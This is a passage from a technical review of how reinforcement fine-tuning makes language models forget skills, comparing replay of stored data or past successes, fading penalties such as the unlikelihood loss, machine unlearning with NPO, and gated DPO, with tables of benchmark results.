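These are some of the results, in percent. Uniform replay used the same data as RECAP with fixed weights:

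| Training | LISA (outlining objects) | OCRBench v2 (text in images) | MathVerse | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 39.5 | 26.3 | 25.6 |
| Reasoning only | 57.6 | 38.6 | 40.7 | 33.9 |
| Uniform replay | 65.2 | 38.1 | 36.1 | 31.9 |
| Uniform replay with KL penalty | 65.1 | 39.6 | 34.0 | 29.6 |
| RECAP | 67.2 | 39.7 | 40.8 | 34.2 |

Uniform replay prevented the loss on LISA but reduced the improvement in mathematics, probably because reasoning problems made up less of each batch. RECAP avoided this trade-off, which is a surprisingly large benefit from such small changes in weight. Phan and colleagues report a single score for each method, so some of the benefit could be due to chance.

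The evidence that replay protected performance on LISA is convincing, but LISA closely resembles the replayed RefCOCO task. Replaying images of text helped less on OCRBench v2, where uniform replay scored slightly below the reasoning-only run. The other seven benchmarks in the study improved even without replay, so they can't show whether replay protects skills missing from the replayed data. Replay also didn't require removing penalties. The model kept its ability to locate objects even though GRPO penalized boxes that scored below average on the replayed task.

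### Replay data written by the model

Developers often can't obtain a model's original training data, but the model can generate a substitute. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning Nemotron 3 Super, an open model, on a mixture that included some of its original post-training data and new responses from the unmodified model. The developers could generate responses for the skills they wanted to keep, such as chat and instruction following.

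*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) tested self-generated replay in a tiny model that learned addition, reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn. Replay eliminated forgetting without stored examples.

The effect of replay depends on where the replayed answers come from. In *InstructReplay* (2026), models learned new facts through supervised fine-tuning. Their accuracy on MATH-500 fell by only 0.2 points with replay of the original model's own responses, compared with 4.3 points with replay of answers from an existing dataset. This agrees with the earlier evidence that training on a model's own text causes less forgetting. However, the protection required a lot of extra computation, because it doubled the number of sequences per step and used roughly ten times as many replayed tokens as tokens about the new facts.

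### A buffer of successful attempts

Replay can also preserve solutions that a model discovers during reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues added this kind of replay to GRPO:

1. Store the model's successful attempts in a buffer.
2. At each training step, select problems from the buffer, favouring those the model rarely solves, and draw a stored success for each.
3. Add 0.1 times the average log-probability of the tokens in those successes to the GRPO objective.

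The added term works like supervised fine-tuning. It makes the stored attempts more likely without using the probability ratios that can make ordinary updates on old attempts unstable.

A problem's chance of selection is proportional to (1 − P) × w, where P is its success rate in the most recent group of attempts and w is a cooldown factor. For example, 1 − P is 0.875 for a problem the model solved once in eight attempts and 0.125 for one it solved seven times. This weighting counteracts the buffer's bias toward easy problems, which produce the most successes.

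The cooldown factor drops to 0 when training replays a problem, then rises steadily to 1 over a period equal to one pass through the training set. P changes only when the model makes new attempts at the problem, so without a cooldown, an outdated low value could cause training to replay the same problem repeatedly.

### Why replay can offset a harmful penalty

Replay can restore probability that a correct attempt has lost, but it doesn't remove the penalty on failed attempts. It works best when the correct attempt has lost a lot of probability, which is when GRPO is least able to restore it.

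Suppose a problem has one correct answer, consisting of a single token with probability p. In the version of GRPO that Shen and colleagues used, the expected push on that token's logit is about p(1 − p) per attempt. Replay with a weight of 0.1 adds a push of 0.1(1 − p). If training uses the problem equally often for both, they compare as follows:

| Probability of the correct answer | Chance of a success in eight attempts | Push from GRPO | Push from replay |
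|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 99.6% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 57% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 8% | 0.01 | 0.10 |

When the correct answer is common, GRPO causes most of the increase in its probability. When that probability falls to 0.01, more than 90% of groups contain no success and produce no GRPO update. Replay still raises the answer's probability, and once the model samples the answer more often, GRPO can reinforce it again.

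The same issue affects rare solutions when a problem has several correct ones. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that GRPO reinforces common solutions more often, while a solution that the model doesn't sample loses probability to those it does. Replay helps here too, but only partly, because it draws evenly from a problem's stored successes, which will include more copies of the common solutions.

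Replay can also protect sound steps in failed attempts if the same steps appear in a stored success. It doesn't directly protect a valid method that the model has never completed successfully, because the buffer contains no example of it.

### Results on the trained tasks

Shen and colleagues compared GRPO with and without replay for the same number of gradient steps, again measuring unrecovered loss (the drop from a problem's best success rate to its final one). In each cell, the result without replay comes first:

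| Task and model | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Pass@64 before training | Unrecovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 93.4 / 96.6 | 98.0 / 100.0 | 76.4 | 5.7 / 2.4 |
| Cryptarithm, Qwen2.5-3B | 31.8 / 58.6 | 31.8 / 59.4 | 22.4 | 0.2 / 1.7 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | 23.1 / 25.5 | 54.0 / 62.7 | 63.6 | 9.6 / 3.4 |
| Mathematics, Llama3.2-3B | 19.7 / 19.9 | 42.7 / 57.8 | 60.2 | 7.7 / 1.7 |
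| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 34.4 / 41.3 | 68.8 / 75.5 | 77.3 | 17.5 / 4.5 |
| Programming, Qwen3-1.7B | 63.0 / 65.2 | 70.3 / 83.7 | 84.8 | 7.9 / 4.1 |
| Programming, Qwen2.5-3B | 66.7 / 67.0 | 80.0 / 83.5 | 85.8 | 6.3 / 3.2 |
| Programming, Llama3.2-3B | 60.5 / 59.6 | 69.8 / 77.9 | 80.8 | 9.1 / 6.6 |

Replay raised pass@64 in all eight settings and reduced unrecovered loss in seven. In mathematics and programming, it brought pass@64 close to the original model's level but never above it. It mostly preserved solutions the original model could already find.

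Replay raised accuracy most on Cryptarithm, the letter-and-digit addition puzzles on which the model had stopped learning early under ordinary GRPO. With replay, the model recovered some forgotten solutions and continued to have both successes and failures on more puzzles, so it kept learning and reached 58.6% accuracy instead of 31.8%. Its unrecovered loss was slightly higher with replay, but it had also found more solutions that it could later forget.

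These results don't show that penalties caused the forgetting. Shen and colleagues also added replay to their supervised experiments, in which the model trained only on successes in their original order. In all six settings, unrecovered loss fell by 0.8 to 6.9 points and pass@64 rose. Replay therefore counteracts forgetting that occurs without penalties. Researchers could test whether it also counteracts penalties specifically by comparing its benefit in GRPO runs with and without them.

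### Replay compared with two alternatives

A KL penalty keeps a model near its starting point, so it can't specifically protect what the model learns later. In Shen and colleagues' mathematics experiments, coefficients of 0.001 and 0.01 both limited learning and left more unrecovered loss than replay did. In programming, where the original model could already solve most problems within 64 attempts, the stronger penalty preserved that ability well but sharply reduced learning.

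Replay also allowed faster training. On mathematics, GRPO collapsed at learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 6 × 10⁻⁶, and a KL penalty didn't reliably prevent this. Runs with replay remained stable. Ouyang and colleagues similarly found that replaying pretraining text made PPO less sensitive to the learning rate.

The other alternative was the historical baseline described earlier, which can penalize a group of failures by comparing them with past rewards for the same problem. On programming, it left more unrecovered loss and a lower pass@64 than replay. A record of past rewards can show that the model used to solve a problem, but it doesn't contain the solution, so penalizing current failures helps restore that solution only indirectly.

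### The costs of replay

Past successes take little storage. If a run makes 1,024 attempts per step for 1,000 steps, a third succeed, and each success contains 3,072 tokens (the limit in the mathematics experiments), storing the successes at four bytes per token would take about four gigabytes. The extra training adds more overhead. In the mathematics runs, each step replayed one attempt for every two new ones, although replayed attempts don't have to be generated again.

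Replay can also slow learning. In all six mathematics and programming settings, it reduced the attained gain (the rise from a problem's initial success rate to its best). For Qwen3-8B, the attained gain fell from 28.2 to 22.1 points, but the unrecovered loss fell by more. For Llama on mathematics, the two effects almost cancelled, so pass@1 barely changed. Part of the reduction in attained gain may be harmless, because it also includes temporary peaks that the model soon loses.

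Old successes can become a poor match for the current model. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) raises this concern about replaying whole trajectories and instead reuses individual actions at important decision points. ReMind, a method from Qin and colleagues, returns to problems the model had mastered and generates new attempts instead of reusing stored answers. This keeps the data matched to the current model, but if every new attempt fails, GRPO has no success to reinforce, whereas a stored success would still be available.

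The hardest part of replaying general data is deciding what to include. Developers can replay perception tasks if they know that perception is at risk, but they may not think to include a skill that no one is monitoring. Replaying broad pretraining text reduces this problem but takes more computation, and InstructGPT still did not fully recover its translation ability this way. Anchoring on random tokens doesn't require developers to choose skills, but it gives less protection to skills close to the training task.

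A buffer of past successes doesn't solve this problem, because it contains only attempts at the training task. Shen and colleagues tested their models, which had up to 8 billion parameters, on the same kinds of problem they had trained them on, and didn't measure unrelated capabilities such as translation or factual recall. Replay might help those capabilities by making training steadier, but it might also harm them. Chen and colleagues found severe forgetting when they repeatedly trained a model on answers it had generated before training began, and a replay buffer also contains old text. The low weight on replay and the fresh attempts alongside it should reduce that risk, but measuring the reduction would require tests on unrelated benchmarks.

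## Penalties that fade as the punished answer becomes unlikely

Anchoring and replay mostly leave the penalty for a failed attempt unchanged and counteract its effects. Another remedy weakens the penalty as the failed answer becomes less likely. This can prevent some severe collapses when models train on stored text. It should help less in on-policy training, and its simplest form penalizes sound steps that the model assigns high probability much more than GRPO does.

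### Two ways to lower a probability

An ordinary negative update lowers log p, where p is the probability of the penalized token. With an advantage of −1, it pushes that token's logit down with a strength of 1 − p. The unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), also makes the token less likely, but with a different strength. Its slope with respect to p is 1/(1 − p), and p changes with its own logit at a rate of p(1 − p), so:

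push on the logit = 1/(1 − p) × p(1 − p) = p

| Probability of the penalized token | Push from lowering log p | Push from the unlikelihood loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

When a punished token's probability has already fallen to 0.01, the ordinary penalty is still at almost full strength, while the unlikelihood loss has almost no effect.

The unlikelihood update is the ordinary update multiplied by p/(1 − p), so it changes the logits in the same proportions. The squeezing effect remains, but it is much smaller for rare tokens. In the earlier four-token example, an ordinary penalty on token D, which has a probability of 0.05, raised the favourite from 0.60 to 0.71. An unlikelihood penalty with the same step size raises it only to 0.607.

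### Why fresh attempts need it less

On-policy training penalizes a token only when the model writes it, which happens with probability p. The average push from ordinary penalties on the token is therefore p(1 − p), or 0.09, 0.25 and 0.0099 for the three probabilities in the table, so it already fades as the token becomes unlikely. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which an answer with zero probability receives no update.

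Individual updates can still be large when the model writes a rare token. An unlikelihood loss would nearly eliminate these large updates, which could reduce noise even in on-policy training.

Stored failures lack this protection, but GRPO's probability ratio restores it. If a token had a probability of 0.5 at sampling and now has 0.01, the ratio is 0.02, which cuts the push from 0.99 to about 0.02. Clipping then removes the remaining push. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits PPO's clipped loss into separate terms for rewards and penalties. With a typical lower limit of 0.8 on the ratio, the penalty term stops lowering a token's probability once it has fallen by 20% since sampling.

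Penalties that fade should therefore matter most when training doesn't use these ratios, or when the failed attempts come from people or other models and no suitable ratio is available.

### A remedy for repetition

*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the unlikelihood loss to stop language models from repeating themselves. When the paper's model always chose the most likely next word, 44.2% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text.

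They first used the loss during ordinary training on Wikipedia articles, to penalize words that had already appeared in the passage, except the correct next word. In a second stage of 1,500 updates, they had the model continue passages and penalized the phrases it repeated. About half of these updates still used the original training loss.

| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Perplexity |
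|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 25.64 |
| Penalties on earlier words | 28.3% | 26.91 |
| Penalties on repeated phrases | 13.7% | 25.42 |
| Both | 5.8% | 26.72 |

Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts real text, hardly changed. This suggests that the penalties did little damage to general language modelling. However, the test text came from the same collection as the training text, and ordinary training continued alongside the penalties. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) later combined the method with reinforcement learning, again to improve text generation.

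### The cost to confident sound steps

The unlikelihood loss is well suited to reducing repetition because a model stuck in a loop is often very confident about the next word, and that word is the mistake. In a failed mathematical solution, many of the most confident tokens are routine and correct. The unlikelihood loss pushes the probability of these tokens down hardest, while GRPO largely leaves them unchanged.

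Suppose a failed attempt has 900 tokens with a probability of 0.99 and 100 with a probability of 0.5. With an advantage of −1, the ordinary pushes total 59, with 9 on the confident tokens. The unlikelihood pushes total 941, with 891 on the confident tokens. A penalty that fades as an answer becomes unlikely can therefore do more harm to sound steps.

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, used the loss on exactly this kind of data. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned two Qwen2.5-Math models on 50,000 correct solutions from a stronger model. In one version, they also penalized 50,000 incorrect solutions to which the original model had assigned high probability. Each cell gives average pass@1, then pass@k, on six mathematics benchmarks, with 128 attempts per problem on five of them and 64 on the other:

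| Model and stage | Correct solutions only | With unlikelihood penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before reinforcement learning | 26.2 / 69.0 | 25.6 / 69.4 |
| 1.5B, after | 28.4 / 68.2 | 29.0 / 68.8 |
| 7B, before | 38.8 / 80.6 | 37.0 / 79.1 |
| 7B, after | 41.3 / 76.6 | 41.3 / 74.5 |

The penalties made little difference, perhaps because the researchers gave them a weight of only 0.0001. Tripling that weight lowered the 1.5B model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, measured before any reinforcement learning, from 35.4% to 26.7%. Multiplying the original weight by five lowered accuracy less, to 30.2%, so the relationship is noisy.

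*Negative Self-Distillation* (Pei, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to avoid penalizing harmless tokens. The model writes an instruction intended to make itself reason badly, such as "act as a careless reasoner." For each token in an ordinary attempt, the method compares the token's probability with and without that instruction. It penalizes the token only if the instruction makes it more likely, in proportion to the increase.

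They also replaced −log(1 − p) with 1/(2 − p), which pushes the logit with a strength of p(1 − p)/(2 − p)². This is about 0.01 when p is 0.99, 0.11 when p is 0.5 and 0.0025 when p is 0.01, so the push is weak when the token is either very likely or very unlikely.

Without any correct answers or rewards, the method raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks by 2.3 points for a 1.7B model, 7.5 for a 4B model and 6.0 for an 8B model. But it may not work by identifying flawed reasoning, since irrelevant Wikipedia articles worked nearly as well as the bad instruction. The 4B model also used words such as "wait" about twice as often, so it may have improved partly by checking its work more.

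Limiting the penalty on failed attempts in these two ways didn't keep training stable on its own. When Pei and colleagues removed the KL penalty, which holds the model near its starting point, the 4B model drifted far away and training collapsed after about 120 steps. They tested only mathematics, so the results don't show what happened to other skills.

### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning is meant to remove particular information, such as private data, from a trained model without damaging the rest of what it learned. A common method, gradient ascent, repeatedly lowers the log-probability of the unwanted text. This tests how ordinary penalties on stored text affect a model when no rewards balance them.

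Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that gradient ascent quickly destroyed a model's general performance and left it writing gibberish. They proposed negative preference optimization (NPO), which multiplies each update by:

2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

Here p is the current probability of the whole unwanted answer, p₀ is its probability under the original model, and β controls how quickly the penalty fades. If β is 1, the multiplier starts at 1, then falls to 0.18 when the answer is a tenth as likely as it was under the original model and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. If β is 0.1, the multiplier is still 0.77 when the answer is a hundredth as likely. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. Unlike the unlikelihood loss, NPO starts at full strength even on an answer that was already unlikely.

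For a simple classifier, and under some conditions on the data, they proved that gradient ascent moves the weights in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them in proportion to its logarithm. The earlier model with a single logit shows why a fading penalty slows down. Suppose the unwanted token starts with a probability of 0.5, and training takes many small steps:

| Total step size | Fall in the logit, lowering log p | Fall in the logit, unlikelihood loss |
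|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 99 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 6.9 |

With the unlikelihood loss, the token's probability ends at about 0.1%, which is low enough for most purposes. The ordinary penalty keeps moving the weight long after the probability falls to that level. According to the second-order account of forgetting, this movement can increasingly damage any skill that depends on the same weight.

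### What the unlearning experiments found

Zhang and colleagues tested the methods on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat on all the authors, then tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. They used a statistical test to check whether the resulting model behaved differently from one that had never been trained on those authors. A separate utility score measured general ability and real-world knowledge.

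When the goal was to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent came closest to the comparison model after six updates, then deteriorated sharply. Adding training on the remaining authors did not prevent this. At 5%, only methods based on NPO passed the statistical test. At 10%, only NPO combined with training on the remaining authors passed while preserving most of the model's utility.

The last result shows that fading alone was not enough. The researchers also trained the model on the remaining authors, a form of replay, and utility improved steadily as they gave this training more weight. To forget half the authors successfully, they gave it five times the weight of the penalty, and to forget 90%, twelve times.

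This is stronger evidence of harm to unrelated capabilities than most reinforcement learning experiments provide, because the utility score covers knowledge the model was not supposed to forget. It shows that repeatedly penalizing stored text can ruin a model's general ability. But gradient ascent lacks the rewards, fresh attempts and clipping that limit penalties in GRPO, so the result doesn't show that GRPO's penalties do similar damage.

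Wang and colleagues later studied how NPO changes a model over a whole training run. They collected the final model's answers, then used gradients at earlier checkpoints to estimate whether each update made those answers more likely. NPO's updates did so throughout training, even though NPO includes no replacement answers to train on.

In PPO and GRPO, rewards moved the model toward its final answers and penalties moved it away. The researchers suggest that penalties help the model keep exploring. A simpler explanation is that rewarded and penalized attempts have similar gradients, so most of their effects cancel, as in the earlier example with equally similar attempts. Either way, penalties that have a steady effect in unlearning may not have one in reinforcement learning.

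### Gating and steering

DPO also trains on stored failures, and its penalty can continue after a rejected answer has become very unlikely. Mouiche and Bahi add a gate that multiplies the rejected answer's term in the loss by:

g = 1 / (1 + e^(−50(s − 0.1)))

Here s is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The gate falls from 0.99 when s is 0.2 to 0.5 when s is 0.1 and 0.08 when s is 0.05. A variant sets s to the tenth percentile of the token probabilities and lowers the threshold from 0.1 to 0.005.

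They trained a small model, Pythia-410M, on human preferences and measured changes in log-likelihood from its supervised starting point. The margin is the preferred answer's log-likelihood minus the rejected answer's:

| Method | Change in margin | Preferred answers | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO with the gate | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| DPO with the percentile gate | +8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |
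| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |

The gate prevented most of the loss for unrelated responses, but it also reduced the margin between the preferred and punished answers by about 40%, so part of the benefit may come from separating them less. Cal-DPO, which trains toward a fixed target instead of an ever larger margin, gave much of the same protection without a gate. The gate also changes more than the penalty, because it keeps the reward for preferred answers active for longer.

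Language-model judges compared answers to 30 prompts and preferred those from the gated models in 52.0% to 68.7% of comparisons, depending on the judge, model and method. The study did not include standard benchmarks, so it remains unclear whether the gate protects unrelated skills.

Huo and colleagues instead try to reverse the squeezing effect after it occurs. Their method, SPS, alternates GRPO with a stage that makes some of the model's recent attempts more likely. This stage samples three of every eight attempts, favouring those to which the model assigns low probability. These include failed attempts, so the stage can restore probability that GRPO's penalties have removed, but it can also make mistakes more likely again.

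For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, SPS raised pass@128 on BRUMO, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, from 53.33% with GRPO to 63.33%, a gain of three problems. SPS also adds a stage of training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of counteracting penalties.

### Smaller penalties for stored failures

Another approach is to give failures less weight than successes. This reduces the damage per step, but a constant weight doesn't make the penalty fade. In the single-logit example, a weight of 0.2 on the ordinary penalty cuts the final fall from 999 to 199, which is still far more than necessary.

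*RIFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined a smaller weight with a fading penalty. It trained on all of eight attempts per problem from the original model, with a weight of 1 for successes and −0.2 for failures. For failures, it replaced log p with p. For a single token, this gives a push of p(1 − p), the same as the average push in on-policy training.

The justification given for the change is a proof that the slope of log p with respect to p becomes infinite as p approaches zero. This overstates the danger, because the push on the logit never exceeds 1. The more serious problem is that the push continues even after the punished answer has become unlikely.

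The formula multiplies the update by the probability of the whole answer, which could make the penalty negligible. If an answer has 500 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, its total probability is about 10⁻²³. A version that treats each token separately would not have this problem.

These are average accuracies on seven mathematics benchmarks after training on MATH:

| Model | Before training | Successes only | DPO | RIFT |
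|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 22.5 | 25.6 | 31.0 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.0 | 45.8 | 40.7 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.5 | 42.4 | 41.6 | 44.3 |

RIFT did best, but the success-only runs used a learning rate five times as high, so the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. Changing the penalty's weight had little effect. In repeated runs, the smallest model averaged 37.5% with a weight of −0.2, 36.8% with −0.5 and 37.2% with −0.8. These differences are within the variation between runs.

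On-policy experiments sometimes favour the opposite balance, as with Weighted-REINFORCE. This contrast makes sense if fresh sampling already limits penalties on abandoned answers.

The best weight may also change during training. Wang and colleagues tried several schedules, including one that strengthens GRPO's penalties as more groups contain only successes. Their adjusted versions of GRPO scored higher than the standard one on function calling, a simulated retail-service task and mathematics. They didn't test whether the schedules affected unrelated skills.

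### The missing test

A limited literature search found no experiment that adds an unlikelihood-style loss to reinforcement fine-tuning and measures unrelated capabilities. Mu and colleagues also tested their small models on GPQA and MMLU-STEM. The models beat conventional supervised fine-tuning on both, but these benchmarks test technical subjects close to mathematics.

Liu and colleagues came closer when they trained Llama-3.2-3B on general preference data. With RIFT, its score rose from 12.2% to 18.6% on IFEval, from 19.4% to 24.9% on TruthfulQA and from 52.3% to 55.9% on HellaSwag. But DPO also improved all three scores, and the researchers did not compare RIFT with an otherwise identical run that used ordinary penalties. The training used stored answers, so it was not on-policy.

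A direct test would compare GRPO with a version whose penalties fade, using both fresh and stale attempts. The fading version could multiply each ordinary penalty by p, so the push is p(1 − p), to avoid penalizing sound steps more heavily when the model is confident in them. Researchers would measure translation, factual recall and other unrelated skills when the runs have equal success on the training task. If persistent penalties on abandoned answers cause forgetting, fading should reduce it much more with stale attempts, especially when training doesn't correct for their age.

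Fading is also a drawback when even rare failures are unacceptable. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes a method that searches for low-reward outputs and lowers their log-probability, alongside an ordinary reinforcement-learning loss. A penalty that faded with probability would have little effect on the rarest of these outputs. For such failures, developers may have to keep the penalty strong and protect other skills by anchoring or replay.
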